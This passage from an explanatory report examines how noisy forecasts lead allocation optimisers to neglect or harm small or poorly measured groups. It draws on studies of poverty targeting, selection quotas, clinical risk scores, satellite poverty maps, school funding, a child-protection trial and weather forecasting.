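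Aigner and Cain doubted that such deductions are large in practice, partly because a big firm can absorb individual mistakes. That argument is even stronger for an optimiser that adds up welfare over many people. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel in the total, so the optimiser gains little by penalising uncertainty about any one person. Its neglect of the minority in the example comes entirely from shrinkage.

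### Forecasts that disappoint more for one group

An optimiser that relies on raw estimates will also usually overestimate how much good it has done, because the options with the highest forecasts tend to be those whose forecasts are too high. This effect, the optimiser's curse, is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others, since errors are then less likely to determine the choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures, but this pattern remained.

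When noise differs between groups, so does the gap between forecast and actual gains among those chosen. In the treatment example, the majority members chosen on raw estimates have an average forecast of 17.2 and an average gain of 15.8, a shortfall of 1.4 points. The minority members chosen have an average forecast of 20.6 and an average gain of 12.1, a shortfall of 8.5. These minority patients would look unusually promising, mostly because of large forecast errors. Comparing their outcomes with the forecasts later might lead to the wrong conclusion that the treatment works less well for minority members, even though the two groups benefit equally on average.

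Shrinking the forecasts, as Smith and Winkler recommend, removes the expected disappointment in both groups if the assumed distribution of true values is correct. But it also leaves the minority with fewer places, because it lowers the minority's high forecasts more than the majority's.

### Dividing money by uncertain need

The examples so far concern who gets a fixed treatment. Many anti-poverty programmes also decide how much each household gets, and they usually have to predict household income from things such as housing quality, education and possessions. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, studies how a programme should divide a fixed budget when each prediction comes with a standard error. The aim is to bring households as close as possible to the poverty line. The loss for each household is

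(poverty line − income − transfer)²,

so large remaining gaps count heavily, and payments that lift a household above the line also count against the programme.

With perfect information, the best policy raises the poorest households to a common income level and gives nothing to anyone above it. Each recipient gets their poverty gap (the distance between their income and the poverty line) minus a cutoff that makes the total fit the budget. The plug-in rule does the same with predicted gaps. Suppose two households have predicted gaps of 60 and 40 and the budget is 40. The cutoff is 30, and they receive 30 and 10. If the first prediction is very noisy and shrinks to 48, while the second is precise and stays at 40, the cutoff falls to 24 and they receive 24 and 16.

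Yamin proves that the plug-in rule is inadmissible. This means that some other rule with the same budget does at least as well whatever the true incomes are, and does better for some incomes. The proof assumes that prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with known standard errors, and that the average income of households with given characteristics lies within some bounded range. It has three steps:

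1. When incomes have bounds, a rule can be admissible only if it is the best rule for some prior belief about incomes.
2. A rule that is best for a prior belief pays out according to expected poverty gaps. Since incomes have bounds, the expected gaps of two recipients can differ only by a limited amount.
3. Under the plug-in rule, each extra dollar in the difference between two recipients' predicted gaps adds a dollar to the difference between their transfers. A prior belief could produce the same transfers only if the expected gaps always differed by exactly as much as the predicted gaps. But predicted gaps can differ by any amount, so no prior belief fits.

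The proof shows that a better rule exists but does not construct one. Yamin separately develops an empirical Bayes rule, which estimates the distribution of incomes from all the predictions and then shrinks each household's predicted gap according to its standard error. Two households with the same predicted income can therefore receive different amounts. In an example from Mali, the household with the noisier prediction gets less at every low level of predicted income. Part of the savings goes to households with precise predictions that were just too well off to receive anything under the plug-in rule.

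Yamin tested the rules on household surveys from nine African countries. In each of 500 runs per country, Yamin trained a regression on 500 households to predict consumption, then used each rule to divide a budget worth 0.5% of the poverty line per person among the remaining households. The empirical Bayes rule reached 12.3% of poor people, compared with 7.0% for the plug-in rule. It could also match the plug-in rule's average reduction in poverty gaps with 6.7% less spending. Keeping the plug-in rule but switching to a more flexible machine-learning model reached 11.0% of poor people, slightly fewer than keeping the regression and switching to the empirical Bayes rule.

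Most of the improvement came from smaller payments. Under the plug-in rule, 10.6% of the budget went on raising poor recipients above the poverty line, and the empirical Bayes rule cut this to 4.7%. Under both rules, about 19% of the budget went to people who were not poor. Among people living on less than half the poverty line, the share who received something rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. But each recipient got less, and the programme closed slightly less of the group's combined poverty gap, 2.8% compared with 3.0%.

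In Ethiopia, the regression explained so little of the variation in consumption, only about 12%, that all the rules did worse by the squared measure than making no payments at all. The empirical Bayes rule left about a third of the budget unspent. Under a different measure that does not count payments above the poverty line, an optimiser has no reason to hold money back, and Yamin's version of the rule for that measure spends the whole budget. Whether doubtful predictions reduce the total help given therefore depends partly on how much the planner minds helping someone who turns out not to need it.

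Yamin's main text reports results by country and for the extremely poor, but not by ethnicity or any other demographic group, so the simulations do not show whether minorities gained or lost, and either is possible. When a programme predicts a household's income from the survey average for its type, the averages for rare types tend to be less precise. If most members of a small group belong to rare types, those who look poorest would get smaller payments under the empirical Bayes rule than under the plug-in rule. The group could still gain overall if more of its members received something.

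The method also has two limits that matter for small groups. The standard error captures variance, the uncertainty from a limited training sample, but not bias, so a household whose income the model consistently overestimates will still get too little. The rule also assumes that a household's income is unrelated to the precision of its prediction. If people with imprecise predictions are poorer than others, shrinking their predicted incomes towards the overall distribution understates their need, as in the example where the optimiser used the wrong average. Yamin tried a version that allows for such a relationship. It did somewhat worse than the main rule in these surveys but better than either plug-in method.

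### What quotas do to the total

A selection quota requires the decision maker to choose similar shares of each group. The strictest version, demographic parity, requires equal shares. A looser version in US hiring guidelines, the four-fifths rule, requires the lower share to be at least 80% of the higher one. Whether a quota reduces the total value of those selected depends on which ranking it modifies, as Emelianov and colleagues show.

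Suppose the treatment in the earlier example has 100 places, and the optimiser fills all of them. The table gives the average results.

| Rule | Majority members selected | Minority members selected | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ranking | 75.5 | 24.5 | 1,552 |
| Either ranking, with equal selection rates | 90 | 10 | 1,596 |
| Shrunk ranking | 99.3 | 0.7 | 1,610 |
| Full information | 90 | 10 | 1,702 |

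Raw and shrunk ranking put the members of any one group in the same order, so under an equal-rate quota they select the same people. The quota raises the total from 1,552 if the optimiser was using raw ranking and lowers it from 1,610 if it was using shrunk ranking. It improves on raw ranking by moving places to people with more reliable estimates. For example, raw ranking puts a minority member with a raw estimate of 17 above a majority member with a raw estimate of 16, even though the minority member's expected gain is 11.4 and the majority member's is 14.8.

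In the simplest version of the model, Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal selection rates always raise the total under raw ranking, except when there are places for exactly half of the candidates, where they change nothing. Looser quotas never lower it. Under shrunk ranking no quota can raise the expected total, but the loss has a limit. If there are places for at most half of the candidates and the average true value is not negative, then

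(total under shrunk ranking) / (total with equal rates) ≤ 1 + p(v − 1) / (p + (1 − p)v),

where p is the noisy group's share of the candidates and v is the standard deviation of its raw estimates divided by that of the other group's. In the example, p is 0.1 and v is 2, so shrunk ranking can beat the quota by at most about 5%. The actual difference is 0.9%.

Under raw ranking, the quota raises the total by taking places away from the minority. Emelianov and colleagues acknowledge that this is counterintuitive. They stress that the noisy group in their model need not be a minority, and that shrunk ranking is the better description when the noise comes from a lack of data. In that case, a quota gives the minority more places, as its supporters usually expect, and slightly lowers the total.

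Even under raw ranking, equal selection rates can lower the total over a range of budgets if the groups differ in bias or average true value as well as in noise. Emelianov and colleagues tested this on the 2009 results of 384,977 candidates in an Indian entrance examination. They treated the marks as true values and added artificial noise, which in most of their tests was several times larger for women. Equal rates raised the average mark of those selected by up to about 20% when the noise for women was large and places were few. They lowered it by about 2% when the noise was similar for men and women, because more men had very high marks.

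A later check on candidates can also change the effect of a quota. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) added a second stage that reveals the true value of everyone on a shortlist, as a good interview might. Shortlisting the same proportion of each group raised the quality of the final selection if the shortlist was only slightly longer than the number of places, or if it included a large share of all candidates. It could lower quality for shortlists between those lengths, but by much less than it raised quality for the others.

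A quota corrects how many members of a group receive help, but it doesn't improve the selection of those members. In the treatment example, equal treatment rates give the minority ten places, the same number as under full information. The minority members chosen gain 13.1 points each on average, compared with 17.0 under full information, because the optimiser still chooses them using the same noisy estimates.

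## When does the error lead to harm rather than neglect?

When an optimiser allocates scarce help, the people it misses usually end up no worse off than before. But a new tax, a drug guideline or the closure of a rail line affects people whether or not the optimiser has predicted its effect on them correctly. A forecasting error then causes harm if the optimiser underestimates a loss so large that a correct forecast would have led it to reject the action.

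### Harm with and without a forecasting error

Suppose a policy gives one point of welfare to each of 900 majority members and takes six points from each of 100 minority members. Total welfare rises by 300, so an optimiser with perfect forecasts adopts the policy even though it predicts the minority's loss. If the policy instead takes 12 points from each minority member, total welfare falls by 300 and the optimiser rejects it.

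Suppose the optimiser has measured the effect only among the majority and assumes it is the same for everyone. In both cases it forecasts a gain of 1,000 and adopts the policy. The error causes the harm only in the second case.

The break-even loss, which is nine points here, rises as the minority shrinks. If the minority is a share s of the population and each majority member gains g, the general formula is

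break-even loss = g × (1 − s) / s.

If a group makes up 1% of the population, each member would have to lose 99 points to offset a one-point gain for everyone else. If well-being runs from 0 to 10, nobody can lose more than ten points, so no loss to a group smaller than about 9% of the population can outweigh that gain.

Better forecasts could still help such a group if the optimiser has other options. Suppose it could exempt the minority from the policy that lowers each member's welfare by six points. With perfect forecasts it would do so, because the total would rise by 900 instead of 300. If it forecast a one-point gain for everyone, it would not, because the exemption would reduce the predicted total gain from 1,000 to 900.

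When an action applies to everyone, forecast errors that scatter around the true values do little damage, because they mostly cancel in the total. But in the 12-point case, the optimiser's forecast is 13 points too high for every minority member, so the errors add up to 1,300 points.

### Effects that nobody measured

Research on social planning has generally assumed that the planner knows enough to find the best action, but *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty* points out that the consequences of decisions are often highly uncertain. A planner who doesn't know how an action affects a group must still enter some number for it in the sum, and leaving the group out has the same effect as entering zero. In the 12-point case, the forecast total is then +900 and the policy goes ahead. That zero is 12 points too high for every member of the group, though it may look like a neutral choice.

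The same omission leads to neglect if the missing effect is a benefit, because the optimiser undervalues actions that would help the group, and to harm if the missing effect is a loss. A later evaluation that uses the same records will not reveal the mistake, because it will also show the forecast gain of 900.

Collecting a little data on the group may not change the decision either. Suppose a small study correctly estimates the minority's loss at 12 points per person, but the estimate is so imprecise that the optimiser gives it a weight of only 0.2 and shrinks it towards the majority's gain of one point. The forecast is then a loss of 1.6 points per minority member and a total of +740. The optimiser would reject the policy only if the weight were above about 0.77.

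Shrinking the estimate this much can be reasonable if most policies affect both groups similarly, but the optimiser will then miss many of the cases where the minority reacts differently.

### Recommendations that suit the majority

A model trained on everyone can recommend the treatment that works best for most people, even to a group that would do better on another. Suppose 60% of majority patients respond to antidepressant A and 50% to antidepressant B, while in a minority making up 10% of patients, 30% respond to A and 50% to B. A pooled model that ignores group membership estimates response rates of 57% for A and 50% for B, so it recommends A to everyone, and 570 of 1,000 patients respond. Giving A to the majority and B to the minority would raise that to 590.

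The minority's loss does not benefit the majority here, because doctors can give different patients different drugs. Whether the pooled recommendation harms the minority or neglects it depends on what treatment, if any, those patients would otherwise have received. If their doctors would have prescribed B, 20 fewer of the 100 respond because of the recommendation. If they would have gone untreated, A may still help some of them, though fewer than B would have.

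Technology Networks' *One-Size-Fits-All AI Mental Health Treatment Found To Show Racial Bias* describes a 2026 study by Farrokh Alemi and colleagues at George Mason University. They compared antidepressant recommendations from models that did not use patients' race with those from models that used race and factors particularly relevant to African American patients. The "race-blind" models tended to recommend drugs that were less effective for African American patients, and the race-specific models did better for every antidepressant studied. The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if the patient stopped taking the drug.

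An earlier paper from the same project, *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* (Alemi, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2025), reported more mixed results. The researchers built a general model for each common antidepressant from the insurance claims of about 3.7 million US patients, covering 10.2 million prescriptions. They also built separate models from the records of African American patients in All of Us, a US government health database that over-samples minorities. Each model predicted whether a patient would stay on a drug for ten weeks, which the researchers used as a sign that the drug was working.

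The paper compared general and specific models on African American patients in All of Us, with 438 to 4,463 treatment attempts per drug. For nortriptyline, the general model explained 9% of the variation in response and the specific model explained 30%, as measured by McFadden's R², which is only loosely a share of variation. The differences for other drugs were smaller and often favoured the general model. For paroxetine, the general model explained 28% and the specific model 16%. The general model did better in ten of the 14 drug categories according to the paper's text, but in eight according to its table.

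The nortriptyline result is striking, but it comes from only 804 treatment attempts. Alemi and colleagues also used the same database to choose the specific models' predictors and to compare the models, which may have made the specific models look better than they would on new patients. A model that predicts response more accurately may still recommend the same drug, so the 2025 figures do not show how many patients would have done worse by following the general model's recommendations.

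Pooling data can also help a minority. *Using pre-training and interaction modeling for ancestry-specific disease prediction using multiomics data* compared ways of predicting eight diseases among people of African ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health database. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it. An ordinary regression trained only on people of African ancestry had an average AUC of 0.65, and the same method trained on everyone reached 0.688. The pooled version was worse for three of the eight diseases, including arthritis, where its AUC was 0.683, compared with 0.718 for the version trained only on people of African ancestry. A method that allows the effect of one input to depend on another reached an average of 0.701 on the pooled data. The minority may therefore gain most from a model that is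 trained on everyone but allows the effect of an input to differ between people.

In medicine, however, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. The American Heart Association left race out of its PREVENT equations, which predict heart disease, because including it might wrongly suggest that racial differences are genetic. The equations can instead use a measure of deprivation in the patient's zip code, though an area's average may not describe an individual well.

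Leaving race out of a risk model can lower forecasts for the group at greatest risk. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports that 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients in its sample had a cardiovascular event within three years. Removing race from its model would understate the risk for a Black patient at average predicted risk by about three percentage points. Doctors relying on the lower figure might neglect some patients by never offering the preventive treatment they need, or harm others by withdrawing treatment that an older formula had recommended.

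### Searching through many policies

The optimiser's curse usually gets stronger as the number of options grows. If ten options are equally good, and their forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the highest forecast is too high by about 1.54 standard deviations on average. When the errors are in a minority's estimated losses, the optimiser tends to choose a policy whose harm to that minority it has underestimated.

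Suppose each of ten policies gives every majority member one point and takes ten points from every minority member, lowering the total by 100. The optimiser knows the majority's gain exactly, but estimates the minority's loss under each policy from an unbiased survey with a standard error of two points. It goes ahead if the estimated loss is below nine. If it considers only one policy, it wrongly adopts it about 31% of the time. If it considers all ten, it adopts one more than 97% of the time. The policy that looks best has an average estimated loss of 6.9 points, compared with a true loss of ten.

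Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, analyses this as a form of overfitting, which means choosing something because it fits the accidents of a particular sample. One of the paper's simplest results gives a margin of error that covers every option at once. If a planner compares K options using data on m members of a group, and utility lies on a scale from 0 to 1, then with probability of at least 1 − δ every estimate is within

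√( ln(2K/δ) / (2m) )

of the truth. With ten options and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.06 for a group with 900 people in the data and 0.17 for a group with 100. With 10,000 options, the margins are 0.08 and 0.25. Searching a thousand times as many options therefore widens them by less than half, while having nine times as much data cuts them to a third.

When an optimiser maximises average welfare, the margin of error in that average is at most the population-weighted average of the groups' margins. With the 900 and 100 people above as the two groups, and ten options, this upper bound is about 0.07. The estimate of average welfare can therefore be fairly reliable even when the estimate for the minority is badly wrong.

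Cousins concludes that a planner is more likely to overfit to marginalised groups because researchers often have less data about them. In Cousins's analysis, a model can therefore seem fair in training but be systematically biased against these groups. The argument is mathematical, and its margins describe how large the errors could be, so actual errors will often be much smaller.

When the optimiser maximises a plain total, overfitting is not worse for a group's members just because the group is small. Suppose a policy's effects on individuals have a standard deviation of 12 points in both groups, and a survey covers 324 majority members and 36 minority members, in proportion to their numbers. If the optimiser picks the policy with the highest estimated total from ten equally good ones, it overestimates the effect by about one point per person in each group. The standard error is three times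 as large for the minority, but the minority has only a ninth of the majority's weight in the total, so errors in its estimates have less influence on which policy is chosen.

If the survey misses much of the minority and samples only nine of its members, the overestimate rises to about 3.4 points per minority member and falls slightly, to 0.9, per majority member. If effects vary equally within both groups, the overestimate per member of each group is proportional to the group's population divided by its sample size, so members of a group suffer more from the search when the survey covers a smaller fraction of them.

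Testing the winning policy on a new sample would remove this overestimate on average, because the new errors would not have affected which policy was chosen. But the new sample needs enough minority members to measure their losses, and it would miss any effects the survey does not cover.

### Why the harm may not appear in the figures

Even a large, well-run trial may not show whom an action harms. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) studies programmes whose outcome is either success or failure, such as whether a person finds work after job training. Some people would find work only with the training, some only without it, and for the rest the training makes no difference. Nobody can observe which type a given person is, because each person either gets the training or does not.

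Suppose a trial finds that 40% of a group get jobs without training and 60% get jobs with it. The training may have helped 20 people in every 100 and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 60 and prevented the other 40 from getting jobs they would otherwise have found. Two groups could therefore have identical trial results but very different numbers of people harmed.

Kallus and Zhou examine whether a programme reaches the same share of each group's potential beneficiaries. They prove that data generally cannot identify this share or how it differs between groups. This problem would remain however large the trial.

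The share becomes identifiable if the programme never harms anyone. In that case,

share of beneficiaries reached = (average effect among people treated × fraction treated) / average effect in the whole group.

In the job example, suppose the average effect is 20 percentage points for the whole group and 30 points for the half that the agency trains. The agency then reaches 15 of every 20 people who would benefit, or 75%. But if the training would also cause 10% of people in each half to lose their jobs, more people must benefit to produce the same averages. The agency then reaches 20 of every 30, or 67%.

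Kallus and Zhou think it reasonable to assume that a programme harms nobody if it only gives people something extra, though data cannot confirm this. The assumption is of little use to an auditor looking for harm, because it rules harm out in advance. As an alternative, Kallus and Zhou show how to calculate the range of results that fits the data as one allows for more harm. In the job example, between 0% and 40% of the group could be harmed.

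These limits apply to individuals within a group. A trial can still measure the average effect on the group, so it could detect the 12-point loss in the policy example if enough minority members took part. Once a policy applies to everyone, nobody is left untreated for comparison, so evaluators have to rely on other places or earlier years, which may differ in other ways.

Fairness rules can also give false reassurance. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, warns that a model can satisfy such a rule on its training data but violate it in the population. Osei (2026), in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, examines a related problem, where an optimiser meets the rule exactly on its forecasts but not on the true outcomes.

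In Osei's set-up, an optimiser divides a budget to maximise total forecast benefit, and the rule requires forecast benefit per head to be equal in two groups. The simplest case has one person in each group and enough money to fund one of them fully. Suppose full funding has a forecast benefit of 5 for each person, but a true benefit of 5 for the first and 3 for the second. The optimiser gives each person half the money, so the forecast benefit is 2.5 for each, but the true benefits are 2.5 and 1.5.

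Osei then tested the rule on US census data, using a model that predicted income without race as an input. The test treated a person's income as the benefit of funding them, so it shows how prediction errors affect an allocation but does not represent a real aid programme. The budget could fully fund 30% of people. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

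| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| White people in the data | 121,006 | 105,835 |
| Black people in the data | 8,557 | 12,529 |
| True gap in benefit per head without the rule | $19,112 | $16,357 |
| Forecast gap with the rule | about $0 | about $0 |
| True gap with the rule | $6,577 | $5,846 |
| Share of the original gap remaining | 34.4% | 35.7% |

The rule removed about two thirds of the true gap in each state, but anyone who checked only the forecasts would have concluded that it removed the whole gap. Checking the model's average error would not have helped, because that error was only about $15 in one California test. The test measures inequality between groups, so it does not show that the allocation harmed anyone.

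The remaining gap was close to zero when predictions were perfect and widened as they got worse, so data that made the predictions more accurate should narrow it. Osei argues that collecting more data would not close the gap, because in simulations its average size stayed about the same as the population grew from 500 to 8,000 people. But those simulations held the size of the prediction errors fixed.

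## What has been observed where forecasts guide aid, funding and care?

Forecasts help governments and charities decide where to send aid, how to fund schools, and which patients or children need attention. Researchers have tested several of these systems for errors that affect some groups more than others. Most of the tests measured the errors or simulated who would receive money as a result. Only one of the studies below, on child protection, randomly varied access to a forecast and followed what happened to people afterwards.

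### Poverty maps made from satellite images

Many countries lack recent surveys of household wealth, so researchers train models to estimate it from satellite images. Aid programmes in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have used the resulting maps to choose which areas to help. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested such maps in ten countries, including India, Nigeria and the United States. In each country they fitted a regression to three quarters of the regions where surveys had measured wealth, then predicted the wealth of the remaining quarter. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

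Nationwide, the maps ranked regions by wealth in roughly the right order. The rank correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, was between 0.71 and 0.83. It was usually lower among urban regions alone (0.51 to 0.74) and among rural regions alone (0.40 to 0.82), probably because satellite images mainly show how built-up a place is. This helps to separate rich regions from poor ones in a country where cities are richer than the countryside, but it is little help in telling which of two villages is poorer.

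Aiken and colleagues then simulated aid programmes that choose regions from the map, and compared the results with choices based on the surveys. A programme for the poorest fifth of regions nationwide correctly identified 54% to 71% of them, depending on the country. The range was 46% to 65% for the poorest fifth of urban regions and 38% to 73% for the poorest fifth of rural regions.

In eight of the ten countries, the nationwide programme gave rural areas 1 to 5 percentage points too little aid. The forecasts skewed towards the average, so they overstated the wealth of poor rural regions. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas got 2 to 3 percentage points too much. Wealth depends less on urbanisation in these two countries than in most of the others, and the model probably missed poor city districts because they looked like rich ones.

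Aiken and colleagues tested whether any equally inaccurate measure would have had the same effect by adding random noise to the surveyed wealth figures, so that their mean squared error matched the map's. In the Philippines and the United States, decisions based on these noisy figures gave rural areas too little aid, whereas decisions based on the map gave them too much. The direction of the map's error in those countries therefore came from what the images show, and nobody could have predicted it from the map's overall accuracy.

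Average errors can also be misleading. In Nigeria, the map on average ranked rural areas as poorer than they were, yet the simulated programme still gave them too little. This can happen because only errors that move a region across the cutoff affect who gets aid.

Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. The first adds one constant to all urban forecasts and another to all rural ones, so that each group's average matches the surveys. This often brought the allocation closer to the survey-based one, but it always moved aid towards rural areas, so it could worsen the allocation in the two countries where rural areas already got too much. The second correction sets separate cutoffs for urban and rural regions, and it brought the allocation close to the survey-based one in all ten countries. Both corrections require a reliable record of which regions are urban. In most countries, neither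 helped when the researchers also had to predict from the images which regions were urban.

A large majority can also lose out if the available measurements describe it badly. In the Indian data used in these simulations, rural regions outnumbered urban ones by about 17 to 1, even after the researchers had merged many small villages.

### School funding and errors in official statistics

Under a programme called Title I, the US government gives money to school districts based partly on how many poor children live in each. The numbers come from Census Bureau estimates. Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, estimated how much of the money goes to the wrong districts because of errors in those estimates. Their simulation had four steps:

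1. Treat the published estimate for each district as the true number of poor children.
2. Draw a new set of estimates by adding random errors of the size that the Bureau's guidance suggests.
3. Apply the funding formula to the new estimates, and add up the money lost by districts that now get too little.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the average.

The average loss was $1.06 billion out of $11.7 billion, or about 9%. Steed and colleagues reported that these errors particularly disadvantage marginalised groups, and that changes to the funding rules could reduce the disparity. In their simulations, adding further noise to protect people's privacy raised the loss by only about $50 million.

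Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”*, agreed that the question was important but objected to the method. They argued that using the published figures as the truth is inadmissible, the same flaw that Yamin found in the plug-in rule for cash transfers. They also showed that the simulation's assumptions are inconsistent. If a published estimate equals the true number plus an independent error, published estimates must vary more than true numbers. But the simulation in effect adds an error to the published estimate to get a possible true number, so true numbers must vary more than published ones. Both can hold only if there are no errors.

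Cui and colleagues recalculated the loss using two established ways of shrinking the estimates. One pulls the counts towards zero, most strongly where they are small, and gives a loss of $1.06 billion, almost the same as before. The other pulls each district's poverty rate towards the average and gives $2.385 billion, or about 20% of the money. The misdirected share could therefore be more than twice the original estimate. Cui and colleagues doubted that any single method is best in every context, and the published data alone are not enough to determine which figure is closer to the true loss.

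The privacy noise has caused more public controversy than the older errors. In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau’s Privacy Protection*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) applied the Bureau's privacy method for the 2020 census and the one it used before to data from the 2010 census. Both methods gave nearly unbiased counts on average. Errors were larger for Hispanic and multiracial people than for other groups, and could be large relative to the population of a small place. But they were generally no larger than errors from other sources, such as the census missing people.

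None of this measures how pupils fared. With a fixed budget, every dollar that one district loses goes to another, so welfare falls only if the money would have done more good in the districts that lost it. Giving more to districts with many poor children rests on this assumption, which the simulation does not test.

### Health care: a wrong target and unequal accuracy

The best-known case from health care involved little random error. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted the cost of each patient's care, which hospitals treated as a measure of illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black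 patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A more accurate forecast would not have helped. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $1,000 of spending a year for majority patients and $750 for minority patients, and a programme admits everyone with a forecast cost of at least $6,000. Even if every forecast were exact, majority patients would need six illnesses to qualify and minority patients would need eight. The programme would exclude minority patients with six or seven illnesses because it optimises for cost rather than health need.

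The company that made the score worked with the researchers to change its target. The new version combined forecasts of health and cost, and it reduced the measured bias by 84%. In *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), a KFF podcast episode about bias in patient management, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since the study.

Cancer diagnosis has a clearer target, because a pathologist can usually establish which type of tumour a patient has, but accuracy can still differ between groups. In December 2025, SciTechDaily reported on a study in which Kun-Hsing Yu of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested four models that diagnose cancer from microscope slides. The samples covered 20 types of cancer, and accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models were worse at distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American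 patients and in men, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

Yu and colleagues found three reasons the models were less accurate for some groups. Some groups had fewer slides in the training data. Some cancers were less common in certain groups, which reduced accuracy for those groups even when the numbers of slides were similar. The models could also detect signs of a patient's demographic group in the tissue, including genetic mutations more common in some populations, and used these as shortcuts that failed for other patients.

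The researchers then trained the models to give more weight to differences between cancers and less to differences between demographic groups. This cut the disparities by about 88%, without requiring perfectly balanced training data. Disparities can also shrink because accuracy falls for the group that had the advantage, so a smaller disparity does not necessarily mean better care. The models were still under development, so the study measured diagnostic errors on stored slides, not patient outcomes.

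### A field experiment in child protection

Forecasts based on imperfect data can also improve on decisions made without them. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with a child protection agency in Colorado. Teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they can investigate only about 30%. For a random half of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that forecast each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, and the researchers tracked them using hospital records from across the state.

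Like the hospital risk score, the forecast relied on an imperfect proxy, predicting what the agency would do rather than how much danger a child was in. Several US states had held back from using such tools because of worries about bias. But the workers here could ignore the score, and they knew the details of the current report, which the model did not use.

Children whose cases came with a score did better by 0.05 standard deviations on an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046). Admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child to about 0.13, though this result was less certain (p = 0.068). The number of investigations stayed about the same. Rates of repeat reports and removals from home did not change significantly, although the trial was too small to rule out sizeable effects on removals.

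The results for disparities are less certain than the trial's headline findings suggest. Without the score, children who were Black, Hispanic, female or from low-income families had worse results on the index than other children. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with the score, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after finding that their software had calculated it wrongly. They argue that the estimates are still informative, because someone who initially thought a large increase and a large decrease in the gaps equally likely could use the data to mostly rule out an increase by ethnicity, gender or income.

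The evidence for Black children is the weakest, because the trial included only about 170 of them. In the group without scores, Black children with below-median risk were about 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children at similar risk, while in the group with scores the rates were similar. The change is large, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. Grimon and Mills found no sign that low-risk Black children came to more harm from having fewer investigations, though they note that the trial had little power to detect such an increase.

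With or without the tool, workers investigated children with high scores at about the same rate as those with low scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that having the score let them spend less effort piecing together a family's history and give more attention to the current report. Grimon and Mills also estimated that workers with the score would probably do better than an agency that followed it automatically, both on average and for disadvantaged groups. The trial is therefore good evidence that a forecast can help poorly served groups when people use it alongside other information, but much weaker evidence about an optimiser that acts on forecasts alone.

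### Weather forecasts in rich and poor countries

Weather forecasts affect when farmers plant and whether cities prepare for floods or heatwaves. In *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, Linsenmeier and Shrader (2023) found that, on average, a temperature forecast for seven days ahead in a high-income country was more accurate than one for a day ahead in a low-income country. Forecasts have improved steadily since 1985, but the gap has persisted. Linsenmeier and Shrader attribute part of the gap to the weather, which is harder to predict in some regions, and the rest to unequal observation. Poorer countries have fewer weather stations and balloons, and their stations report less often.

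Forecasting models trained on past weather have recently overtaken traditional physics-based models on many measures. They also cost much less to run, so they could help countries that cannot afford large computers. But they are trained on reconstructions of past weather that are less accurate where there were few observations. Russo (2026), writing for the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, describes tests by Ciira wa Maina and colleagues in Kenya, who ran Google DeepMind's model GraphCast and checked its forecasts against more than 100 weather stations across Africa. Its temperature and rainfall errors were about twice those typical for Europe.

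Other comparisons suggest the opposite. Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, examined six such models' forecasts for 2020 by country and income level. At 12 hours ahead, four of the six did worst in low-income territories. But from 48 hours ahead, all six had larger errors in richer countries, and the difference grew with lead time.

One possible reason for the conflict is that the size of an error in degrees depends on how much the weather varies. Suppose temperatures in a tropical country usually stay within about one degree of the seasonal average. A forecaster who always predicts that average has a typical error of one degree but provides no useful information. In a country further north where the typical variation is five degrees, a forecast with a two-degree error is far more useful, because it accounts for 84% of the variance. Another possible reason is that Masi and Balestriero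 measured air temperature and pressure patterns well above the ground, which farmers and patients don't experience directly.

In *Whose weather is it?*, Olivetti and Messori (2025) compared the main machine-learning model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with its main physics-based one. The machine-learning model was better across most regions and income groups, but on average it worked best in rich, densely populated areas. *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, 2025), a later ECMWF study of surface temperatures from the summer of 2025, found a weaker link with income. It reports that mountains mattered more in the northern hemisphere and oceans in the southern. A model can widen the gap between places while improving forecasts in nearly all of them, so unequal gains alone are not evidence that anyone is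 worse off.

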